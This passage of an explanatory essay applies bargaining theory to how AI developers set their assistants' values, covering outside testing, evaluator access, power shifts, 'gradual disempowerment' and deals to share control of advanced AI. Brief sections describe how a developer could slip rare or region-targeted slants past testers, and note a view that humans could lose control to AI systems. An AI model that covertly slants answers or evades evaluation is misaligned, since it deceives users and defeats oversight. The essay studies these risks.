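Recognising a cheat helps only if people then refuse to deal with it. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who agree not to take steroids. If one of them suspects a competitor of breaking the agreement, he cannot take steroids against that competitor alone, so one suspicion may lead him to break the agreement with everyone. A developer that releases a single assistant is in the same position. If it suspects one rival of slanting its assistant and slants its own in response, it also breaks the agreement with the rivals that stayed neutral.

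Refusing to deal can also have drawbacks. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that Gauthier's narrowly compliant people, who refuse unfair terms, have to put up with free riders. Suppose a developer keeps its assistant neutral because enough users threaten to leave if it becomes slanted. Any one of them could privately decide to stay regardless and still benefit from the others' threat, but if they all reason this way, the threat disappears.

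Koons models this as a prisoner's dilemma. Two people get 2 each if both hold out for fair terms and 1 each if both accept unfair ones. If only one holds out, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3, so both give in. Koons proposes that people who hold out also refuse to deal with those who give in, with anyone who deals with those people, and so on. In his revised example, each person gets 3 if both hold out, and someone who gives in alone gets only 1. But if both give in, each gets 2 and neither gains by holding out alone, so the proposal works only if enough people adopt it together.

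Ordinary users will not shun their friends for using a slanted chatbot, but an association of universities might expel members that buy one.

### What outsiders can check

For an AI developer to be translucent, outsiders need to know whether its model has the values the developer announced and whether the developer will preserve those values.

People can compare a model's answers with the written promises in a published document such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's rule that the model should not assume users want a particular perspective is specific enough to test. A tester can ask about abortion first as a supporter would and then as an opponent would, and see whether the answer shifts to please them. A promise to be fair is much harder to test because people disagree about what fairness requires.

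Such tests can catch a large slant without the developer's help, as the Washington Post's tests did with Gab's assistant Arya. They are less useful against a rare slant. If one answer in 1,000 is slanted, a tester who reads 1,000 answers has about a 37 percent chance of seeing no slanted ones, and needs to read about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Even then, a single slanted answer might be an accident. A developer could also slant answers only for users in one region during the week before a referendum, and testers elsewhere would see nothing unusual.

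Outside evaluators can look for the cause if the developer lets them read its training data and instructions, question its staff and test new versions of the model before release. How much the public learned would depend on what the evaluators were free to publish. If the developer could veto their reports, readers would have to assume that it had held back the unfavorable ones.

A right to delay reports is a milder limit, but a two-month delay could make a report on answers about an election useless to voters.

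Redactions can also prevent readers from checking an evaluation. Suppose evaluators report that an assistant treats abortion neutrally, but the developer removes their questions and results because rivals could learn from them. Readers could not check how the evaluators reached that conclusion. Access also does not help verify a value setting unless the evaluators examine how the model answers contested questions, and a team looking for security flaws might never ask about abortion.

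| Part of the value setting | What the public can check | What an evaluator inside the company can add |
|---|---|---|
| The written rules | Their content and any published changes | Whether staff follow different rules in private |
| Answers to common questions | Most large slants | The training or instructions that produced them |
| Rare or targeted slants | Little, unless a tester happens to trigger one | A search of training data, instructions and records, if the developer provides them all |
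| Whether the rules are impartial | The arguments for and against them | Little, because this is a judgment about values |
| The founders' motives | Public statements and past conduct | Internal messages and conversations with staff |
| Next year's setting | Only what past conduct suggests | Plans, which may change |

Under Gauthier's formula, an honest developer has a reason to let evaluators in. With the earlier payoffs, if *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3 without evaluators, a cheat gets 0.433 and an honest developer 0.383. If evaluators raise *p* to 0.8 and lower *q* to 0.1, the honest developer gets 0.45 and the cheat about 0.37. A developer's openness to inspection can therefore give the public some reassurance, but not much if the developer has kept evaluators away from the answers people are worried about.

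A developer can also retrain its model or change the model's instructions after an inspection, and the evaluators' findings about the old version would not reveal this. Evaluators with ongoing access could notice the change and report it, but only while the developer allows that access.

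## Recalculating when AI makes the developer stronger

In the 100-answer example, the developer and the public could each expect 20 points from a long court fight, so they split the rest evenly and got 50 each. Suppose AI then makes the developer stronger. Its own models do most of its legal work, and most of its revenue comes from businesses that never ask about abortion, so it would keep 60 points without an agreement. The public has come to depend on the assistant and would keep only 10.

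An agreement now adds 30 points (100 − 60 − 10). If the two sides split them equally, the developer gets 75 and the public 25, so the assistant argues for the founders' view in 75 answers out of 100 instead of 50. The developer has gained 25 points without having to break a promise or threaten anyone. Of these, 20 come from its better fallback and 5 from the public's worse one.

| Developer without a deal | Public without a deal | Gain from agreeing | Developer ends up with | Public ends up with |
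|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| 95 | 10 | None | 95 | 10 |

In the last row, the two sides have 105 points between them without a deal, more than they could share with one. This can happen if the public gets its 10 points from a rival's assistant, which takes nothing from the developer. Under a deal, the developer would have to give up 10 answers to leave the public as well off, and would end up with 90 points instead of 95. A deal therefore can't benefit both sides. The developer no longer needs this public's cooperation, so it has no prudential reason to offer a setting the public can accept.

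A good compromise lets a deal benefit both sides even when the developer is somewhat stronger. The opt-in setting, where the assistant argues for the founders' view only if a user asks, gave the developer 60 and the public 80. If that setting is available and the fallbacks are 60 for the developer and 10 for the public, the Nash solution gives the developer 77.5 and the public 45. A deal can then benefit both sides until the developer's fallback reaches 95, compared with 90 without the opt-in setting.

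### Options that count only if they beat the deal

These calculations assume the developer receives the 60 points for as long as there is no agreement. The 60 points might instead be an outside option, which the developer gets only by walking away for good. Many economists think an outside option affects the terms only if it is better than the deal on offer.

Suppose both sides get nothing while they argue, so an even split gives them 50 each. The developer threatens to abandon the country's consumer market and earn 40 elsewhere. The public can ignore this, because the developer would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. If the developer could earn 60 elsewhere, the public would have to offer it 60 to stay, but no more, and would keep the remaining 40.

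Economists call this rule "deal-me-out" and the earlier one, which divides what the two sides gain beyond their fallbacks, "split-the-difference". The table compares the two rules when the public has no fallback.

| Developer's alternative | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 40 | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |
| 60 | 80, 20 | 60, 40 |
| 95 | 97.5, 2.5 | 95, 5 |

*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) credits Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) with the principle that an option is irrelevant unless a credible threat backs it. This principle contrasts with the advice in the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* that the better your alternative to a deal, the greater your power. Under deal-me-out, a developer that improves its alternative from 0 to 50 gains nothing.

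The right rule depends on where the developer's strength comes from. Revenue that keeps arriving during a dispute counts toward the developer's no-agreement point, while the chance to leave for another market is an outside option. AI could increase that revenue and also make leaving more attractive.

The other side may also be unable to check how good the alternative is. A developer might claim that an unreleased model will soon let it manage without the public's goodwill. It could claim this even if it were false, so the public has little reason to make concessions.

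### How people bargain in experiments

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the two rules against each other in a 1989 experiment where people took turns making offers. Deal-me-out predicted the results well. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, found that it also predicted well when people could bargain however they liked. They gave virtual chicken farms to 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens, whose eggs earned them real money.

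The most common agreement gave both people the same amount of money, but on average deal-me-out came closest to what pairs agreed. The Nash solution predicted agreements poorly. In five of the twelve set-ups, an equal split left one person with less than their fallback, the amount they would have had without a deal. A significant number of pairs still split equally when this cost the stronger person up to 44 percent of their fallback, but few did when it cost 62 percent or more.

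Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, tested a weak outside option. One player could take $10 and leave the other with nothing, or let the other divide $30 between them. The players could first sign a binding contract on what each would do. Split-the-difference predicts that the player with the option gets $20 and the other gets $10, while deal-me-out predicts $15 each. Of 24 pairs, 22 agreed on $15 each.

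The evidence is less clear when one person's fallback is worth more than half the total. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), students earned their fallbacks by turning letters into numbers, at 15 pence a word, and then bargained over £10. Standard theory predicts that people split the difference, so each extra pound of fallback should bring a person 50 pence more from the deal. People who bargained freely usually got less than that. But when one person's fallback was above £5, so that an equal split would have left them with less than no deal, they exploited their position about as fully as the theory predicts.

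In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, fallbacks never exceeded 45 percent of the total, and each extra point of fallback gained free bargainers about 0.3 points instead of the predicted 0.5. At that rate, a developer with a fallback of 40 facing a public with 10 would get about 59 points instead of the predicted 65. With a fallback of 60, it could expect close to the predicted 75.

Other experiments fit the theory less well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, found that players without an outside option demanded more than game theory predicted, and that many negotiations ended inefficiently. Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1995), in *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, let one player take a payment and leave instead of making a claim. When the payment was large, players often took it, even though both could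 have done better by sharing the total. The researchers suggest that people learn to compete for a large share more easily than they learn to keep the other side from leaving. A strong developer might therefore reject a deal that would have benefited it, because it expects the public to ask for too much.

The participants in all these experiments played for small sums against strangers, and a company with shareholders may care less about equal splits than a student does. Still, the results suggest that the public's terms may not worsen steadily as a developer grows. The terms could change little while the developer's alternative to a deal is worth less than half of what is at stake, and then worsen quickly. After years of good terms, the public could wrongly believe that its position was secure.

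### Renegotiation when power shifts

Buchanan's islanders disarmed on terms that reflected their strength, but that strength could later change. He addresses this problem in the next chapter of his book, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* (Econlib). In his example, A would get 10 and B would get 2 if they fought. Disarming adds 5 to each, so they have 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that a fight would leave them with 6 each. B would then lose only 1 by going back to fighting, while A would lose 9, so A may agree to move to 13 and 9 without being forced.

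People compare their position with their "renegotiation expectations", Buchanan's term for what they think they could get if everyone bargained again. He predicted that as the existing terms moved further from these expectations, more people would break the rules. The community would then have to spend more on enforcement or change the terms, and he thought changing them might be the only practical option.

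If AI makes the developer stronger, an agreement it once accepted can become worse for it than no agreement. Suppose the developer and the public agreed to split 100 units equally when each would have got 20 without a deal. If the developer could now get 60 without a deal and the public only 10, any new split that gives the developer between 60 and 90 is better for both than a breakdown. The developer therefore has a reason to ask for a larger share, and the public has a reason to agree, however fair the original split was.

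The state can slow this down. Buchanan argued that in a large community, a person with favourable terms has no reason to give them up while the state is able and willing to enforce them. If a regulator will fine the developer heavily for breaking the agreement, the developer's fallback is below 60. But the state may become reluctant to enforce terms that no longer match people's strength. The people whom the terms favour may also control the state and think themselves invulnerable, which Buchanan thought invited disorder or revolution.

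He also expected people whose wealth is property to be more willing to renegotiate than people whose wealth comes from their own skills. A skilled person would keep their skills if the law collapsed, but an heir might lose everything. He thought this partly explained why the children of rich families so often talk about justice. A developer relies on courts to protect its computers and models, so it too has a reason to make concessions. This reason would weaken if AI let it guard its property without the state's help.

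### Compromises weighted by power

Sometimes the alternative to an agreement is a contest that one side wins outright. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each group values winning at 100 and losing at 0.

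If their chances are equal, each group can expect 50 from the race. Both groups can do better by agreeing to keep the large animals and the variety of species that the ecologists care about most, and to remove many of the insects they care about least. Tomasik suggests this might be worth about 60 to each side.

To calculate the terms, he assumes that if the welfarists get *x*, the ecologists can get 100 − *x*²/100. He works out the Nash solution for a race that the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. The other rows use the same formula.

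| Ecologists' chance of winning | Ecologists' expected payoff from racing | Welfarists' expected payoff from racing | Ecologists' payoff from compromise | Welfarists' payoff from compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 63 | 61 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 88 | 34 |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 98 | 15 |

Both sides still gain from a deal when one of them has a 95 percent chance of winning. In the 100-answer example, the developer lost a point for each point the public gained. Here, the ecologists can give the welfarists 15 points and lose only about 2 of their own 100, because the welfarists' first requests are easy to meet. The deal also removes the ecologists' small risk of losing everything. If they were certain to win, they would gain nothing from a compromise.

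Some founders might refuse a compromise even if it required them to give up little. Tomasik notes that an agent who values complete control more than twice as much as half control would rather take a 50% chance of complete control than settle for half. A group that expects to grow stronger should also avoid settling early for too little, just as a start-up's founders may turn down an offer because they expect a better one later. A developer that expects AI to strengthen it has the same reason to wait, while the public has a reason to settle soon.

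Tomasik accepts that these compromises conflict with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. In one example, a farmer believes African Americans should be slaves and does not want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik says a compromise would still be more than 99 percent against slavery, because its opponents are far more powerful. By the same reasoning, a compromise in a society that slaveholders controlled would mostly protect slavery. A power-weighted bargain would therefore support OpenAI's exception for human rights only while the supporters of those rights remained strong.

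### When institutions stop needing people's work

AI could strengthen a developer and also reduce the bargaining power of most people at once. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that depends on taxes builds schools because educated workers produce more. Software companies give engineers free meals and do their laundry because the engineers could work for a competitor.

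If AI can do the same work for less, governments and employers lose much of this reason. Drago and Laine consider the reply that some jobs will survive because people want humans to do them. They say parents may well prefer human teachers, but a state that does not need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

In the earlier test for whether to include a group, AI that replaces workers reduces *b*, the benefit the group brings. AI that replaces police and soldiers reduces *h*, the harm the group could do if ignored, because protests and strikes become less dangerous to those in power.

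Drago and Laine compare this to what happens in some countries that depend on oil or minerals. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

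The comparison shows that rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still provide for their people. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that credible threats of revolt led rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states. Oman's rulers were responding to *h*, as a contractarian would expect. Norway, by contrast, did well because it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil.

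Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with advanced AI. Such a state could spot nearly all plots early and use cheap autonomous drones against an uprising. A ruler who made concessions could also withdraw them once the danger passed. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to prevent the intelligence curse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process across the economy, culture and the state. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying to, because the institutions need human workers. About 60 percent of national output in the United States goes to pay for labour, and around 70 percent of output is consumer spending. Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes mostly without coercion, and on soldiers who could refuse an order to fire on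 a crowd.

A loss of influence in one area can spread to the others. A company that no longer needs many workers can use its profits to lobby against regulation, and then grow richer under weak rules. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income can also backfire, because people then rely on the government for money while it no longer needs their taxes. Votes have been the main source of leverage for people who never use a developer's product. That leverage would shrink if the state drew most of its revenue from the developer.

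Drago and Laine expect the people who control AI to take most of the gains, at least for a while, but Kulveit and colleagues think that even those people could lose control to AI systems, because organisations that insist on human decisions may lose to competitors that don't. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a founder cannot be sure of ending up on the strong side of the 95–10 example. This gives him a reason to want AI systems that treat powerless people well, but only if he takes seriously the risk that he may become powerless himself.

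### Developers' leverage in 2026

Some developers had become much stronger by late 2026. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. A developer with that much revenue can keep a dispute going for longer, which improves both its fallback and its bargaining weight.

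Under Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, new investors would have little say over how the company uses that strength. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), a company held by the seven co-founders would have 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most board members, which belongs to a separate trust. Shareholders who disliked Claude's answers on abortion probably couldn't change them, though they could sell their shares.

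AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. If this continues, researchers will find it harder to influence an AI's values by threatening to resign. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how strong the company's position has become.

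Yet Anthropic was far from self-sufficient. The November report in Fortune put its operating loss for the quarter at $567 million and its future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress, but that computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Lenders, chipmakers and power companies could therefore do the company great harm, but few of them have any reason to care how its assistant discusses contested issues such as abortion.

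Data centers also need land and electricity, which gives some leverage to people who have never used an AI assistant. On 3 November 2026, US voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). Opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. Residents could in principle demand fairer AI values in return for permission to build, but a developer would probably find it easier to offer them cheaper electricity or build elsewhere.

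Competition helps ordinary users more, because a user who dislikes one assistant's slant can switch without giving up much quality. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities that month and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it about a week later. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are only some months behind. If such a model raised the public's fallback from 10 to 40 while the developer's stayed at 60, the equal split would move from 75–25 to 60–40.

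*The Intelligence Curse* compares how bronze and iron weapons affected who held power. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with bronze weapons dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Open-weight models could have a similar effect if people can afford the computers to run them, but they protect the public less if developers keep much more capable models private.

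Courts and governments could also still penalize developers. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary and, like the lawsuits, mainly concern safety. Developers therefore still have reasons to satisfy governments, though not necessarily with impartial settings.

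Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital may take years to reorganise around a model that can already do much of its paperwork, and it will need its staff in the meantime. Such delays make it less likely that most workers will suddenly lose their bargaining power. The argument is less reassuring about AI developers, which can adopt their own tools much faster than a hospital can.

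Developers in late 2026 therefore seem far from so powerful that no deal is worth making. They still depend on many people, but those with the most power over them mostly want money, electricity or safety rather than impartiality. For an ordinary user who wants impartial answers, the best protection is probably a competitor that offers them.

### Whether a larger surplus makes generosity cheap

AI might create so much wealth that a developer could satisfy everyone at almost no cost. For example, a developer that earns 100 a year and spends 5 on meeting a group's demands gives up 5 percent of its income. If its income rises to 10,000 and the demands still cost 5, it gives up only 0.05 percent. Tomasik makes a related point about the far future, when keeping present-day humans alive would take a tiny part of the available resources.

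A self-interested developer needs a reason to include a group, even if including it would take very little. Suppose that AI reduces what the developer loses by satisfying the free users discussed earlier from 5 to 0.1, but that these users now bring it nothing and can do it no damage. The developer would still leave them out, because including them would lose it 0.1. If they could do even 0.5 of damage, it would include them. The smaller loss could therefore protect many groups that keep a little leverage, but it would not protect groups that have lost all of it.

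The missing reason might be the founders' concern for other people. Someone who cares only slightly about strangers may refuse to give them 5 but gladly give them 0.1. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so some developers' aims extend beyond personal wealth. But donors choose whom to help, and people who depend on a founder's kindness cannot hold the founder to it.

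Drago and Laine make a similar objection to the hope that abundance will solve the problem. They accept that abundance could keep people who are losing power comfortable. But they argue that greed has no natural stopping point, and that international tensions have risen even though the world is richer than ever. They think people should worry about the long-term stability of any arrangement that leaves them powerless.

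Wealth also does little to reduce what the founders lose by compromising on contested values. If they want all 100 answers to argue for their view on abortion, each neutral answer leaves them with one fewer, however rich they are. They may even mind that loss more once they can buy everything else they want. They could easily afford to give everyone in the world a free assistant that still argues for their view.

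## Committing to shared terms before anyone knows who will win

A developer that is certain to end up with the strongest AI, however rich it is, loses something by sharing control of that AI's values and gets little in return. But if a rival might win and choose those values instead, the developer may do better to agree on shared terms while the winner is still unknown.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

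One candidate for the shared terms comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a superintelligence, an AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future, to work out what people would want if they knew more, had longer to think and had become more like the people they hope to be.

In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The AI would reason this way about everyone alive, and act where their improved wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so this is not a majority vote. If people would still disagree about abortion after that reflection, the AI should leave the question open.

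Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns that this target is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. Rivals could instead agree early to make it the goal of a later system. They might accept a method even if they disagree about the answer, as two scientists who dispute the mass of an electron can both trust an experiment. The comparison is less reassuring for a moral anti-realist, because an electron has a mass whatever the scientists believe, while two people's wishes about abortion might never converge. Arbital accepts this possibility but argues that while nobody knows the results, nobody has much of a case for getting their own wishes instead of everyone's.

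### Which reasons are prudential

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's design. If the AI will serve only its builders, everyone else has a reason to stop them or to build their own first. A developer that fears sabotage, seizure or a reckless race can accept this argument without caring about fairness.

He was also afraid of making a mistake that humanity could never correct. That fear gives a developer a prudential reason to let its AI look past the founders' present opinions, but not a reason to include other people. The founders could have the AI work out what they alone would want on reflection. If including everyone was a good idea, they would want that on reflection, and the AI would do it. Arbital recognises that the people who build the AI could make this argument.

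Other reasons for impartial AI values appeal to fairness, so founders who don't care about being fair can ignore them. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote that the programmers were ordinary people who did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and that he was trying "not to be a jerk".

One of his arguments falls between the two. He imagined Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, and asked what policy a third party would want the programmers to follow. "I'll delete your name from any advice you give me", he added. Even a selfish adviser would then tell the programmers not to listen to people like Dennis. But if Dennis is building the AI himself, nobody can delete his name. The argument gives Dennis a self-interested reason only if he has to choose a rule before he knows whether he will be the builder.

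The same division appears in the question of whom to include. According to Arbital, the programmers can leave out animals and the dead partly because neither can protest or withdraw political support. Young children and isolated tribes can't either, but Arbital includes them, arguing that ignoring them would be unkind, that their relatives might object, and that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The argument about relatives relies on protection at someone else's request, as discussed earlier, and doesn't help a tribe whose relatives are equally isolated.

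A reader's comment on the page disputes that equal weighting is the Schelling point. A rich person could propose weighting people by their current influence, and a parent of many children could propose counting future generations. The reader also argues that if the aim is to prevent a fight, each party should get enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to defect.

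The builders may also worry about what everyone else wants. Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish 80 percent might vote to exclude the other 20 percent, or to let people create conscious beings and torture them. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project. Such a veto would make sharing safer for the developer, but it would let the developer's side reject the terms the public was relying on.

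### When sharing beats racing

Suppose that being the only one to choose the AI's values is worth 100 to a developer, losing is worth 0, and shared terms are worth 40. If four developers each have a 25 percent chance of winning, each can expect 25 from the race, so all four should agree to shared terms. Shared terms can be worth more than 25 to each developer because some of what they want is compatible.

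A developer with a 60 percent chance of winning can expect 60 from racing and 40 from sharing, so it should race. If racing also carries a 30 percent risk of a ruinous conflict that leaves everyone with nothing, and sharing removes this risk, its expected payoff from racing falls to 0.7 × 60 = 42, which is still slightly better than 40. The developer would share only if the risk were above a third.

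These figures assume that the last point is worth as much to the developer as the first. If the developer's satisfaction is instead the square root of its points, shared terms give it √40, or about 6.3. Racing with no risk of conflict gives it 0.6 × √100 = 6.0, so it prefers to share. In each case, a developer should share if its chance of winning is below the figure in the table.

| How the developer values points | No conflict risk | 30% conflict risk |
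|---|---|---|
| Every point counts equally | 40% | 57% |
| Square root | 63% | 90% |

The square root may suit founders who mainly want to be rich and safe, since a second fortune benefits them less than the first. It fits less well if they mainly want the AI to argue for their view on abortion.

Overconfidence also makes agreement harder. If two rivals each believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning, and neither fears conflict or values each additional gain less than the last, both will race even though at least one of them is wrong. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate the strength of its own and hide the details. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes the same obstacle before the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said its forces were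 good, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work.

### Why an early deal is worth more

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, shows how the gains from a deal change with each side's odds of winning. In its example, the United States and China race for an advantage that would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values resources by order of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, the race is worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, but a deal could give each 5,000.

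The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to be indifferent between a deal and the race.

| Chance that the US wins | Surplus, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning today, but next month's test results will give one of them a 90 percent chance, and neither knows which. Waiting for the results will reduce the surplus from 98 to about 60 percent, whichever side they favor. Forethought proves more generally that the expected surplus can only stay the same or shrink as news arrives. The side that is ahead might still prefer to hold out, but the other can offer it a larger share to settle now. Both sides will accept an equal split only while each has at least about an 8 percent chance of winning.

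Philosophers have long derived impartial rules by imagining people who don't know which position in society they will occupy. John Harsanyi argued that such people would choose the arrangement with the greatest total welfare, and Rawls argued that they would protect the worst off. In the earlier insurance example, healthy people had no reason to pretend they didn't know their own health. Developers in a close race don't have to pretend, because they don't know who will win.

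Developers who don't know which of them will win still know that they are developers. Suppose that five leading companies could each get 45 units of value by sharing control among themselves, or 40 by sharing it with everyone. They would leave the public out unless they thought the public had more than an 11 percent chance of ruining the smaller deal. Uncertainty about who will win therefore gives a developer a reason to be impartial towards its serious rivals. Other people benefit only if they can still disrupt the deal, or if a rival insists on including them.

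### Fearon's commitment problem

An early deal has to hold after one side pulls ahead. Fearon asked why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers was that a state expecting to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength.

Suppose a government and a developer are dividing 100 points a year for ten years. If the government tries to break up the developer now, it has a 70 percent chance of winning all 1,000 points, and each side will lose 100 points in the fight. The government can expect 600 and the developer 200, so both would prefer to split the points 650 to 350 without a fight. But from the second year, AI will have made the developer so strong that the government's chance of winning falls to 20 percent. A fight over the remaining 900 points would then be worth only 80 to the government, and the developer would not need to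 offer it more. Even if the developer hands over all 100 points in the first year, the government gets only 180 by waiting, compared with 600 by fighting now, so it fights now.

In Fearon's own model, which has no final year, the declining side attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning a fight now and later, *c* is the declining side's cost of fighting, and δ is the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9, *p*₁ is 0.3, *p*₂ is 0.8 and a fight costs the declining side one year's total payoff, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01.

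In this model, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. Neither side misunderstands the other or wants a fight. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one. Fearon did not think this caused the war by itself, but it made Germany more willing to risk one.

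Concessions can create the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. A government that gives a developer cheap electricity and public data in return for a promise of impartial answers may likewise find the promise harder to enforce afterwards. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism explains cases like Finland's and preventive war.

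A constrained maximizer would keep its promise, but the government has to know it is dealing with one. Fearon identified a remedy that works regardless of the rising side's character, which is for that side to give away some of the sources of its strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. To use this remedy, a developer would have to give up something it could later use to escape the deal.

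### Devices that might bind a developer

The obvious way to enforce the shared terms is a law that fines or closes any developer whose AI departs from them. But a later legislature can repeal the law, perhaps after a campaign funded by the developer, and a government that depends on the developer may not enforce it. Private contracts may also be hard to enforce. Forethought points out that courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a transfer of income from a contract that does not yet exist, so a promise to share a future AI windfall might be unenforceable. The parties could place money with a third party, but only money they already have.

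A company can also change its ownership rules to give outsiders a veto over changes to its AI's values, or to let an independent trust choose its directors, as Anthropic does for most of its board. But whoever can amend the company's charter can remove the veto. Founders may also pick trustees who agree with them, or move the staff and technology to a new company with different rules.

Outside control of computing power is closer to Fearon's remedy. If a separate body ran the computers and had to approve each large training run, the developer could not secretly train a model with new values. The developer could still get around this by building its own data centres, finding algorithms that need less computing power, or capturing the body. Forethought notes that an enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers would become the most valuable thing to capture, but hopes that AI systems designed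 and inspected by both sides could run such an enforcer without being corruptible. If a government controls the computers instead, the public needs some assurance about the government.

Public pledges are the easiest commitments to make and to break. They work only while the developer needs its reputation, and it may not need it if breaking the pledge would put it permanently ahead of everyone who might punish it.

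AI might allow stronger commitments. Each side could install AI systems that enforce the deal even against their owner, if the other side can verify what those systems will do. Rivals could also gain power at the same pace, so that neither ever becomes strong enough to defect safely. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept both superpowers vulnerable by limiting their missile defences. Matching each other's pace fails if one side can develop a decisive technology in secret.

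A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that the United States and China build a single AI together and align it to "the good". Neither country would then have a separate system to defect with. An anti-realist would want the builders to replace "the good" with something they could agree on, such as Yudkowsky's proposal.

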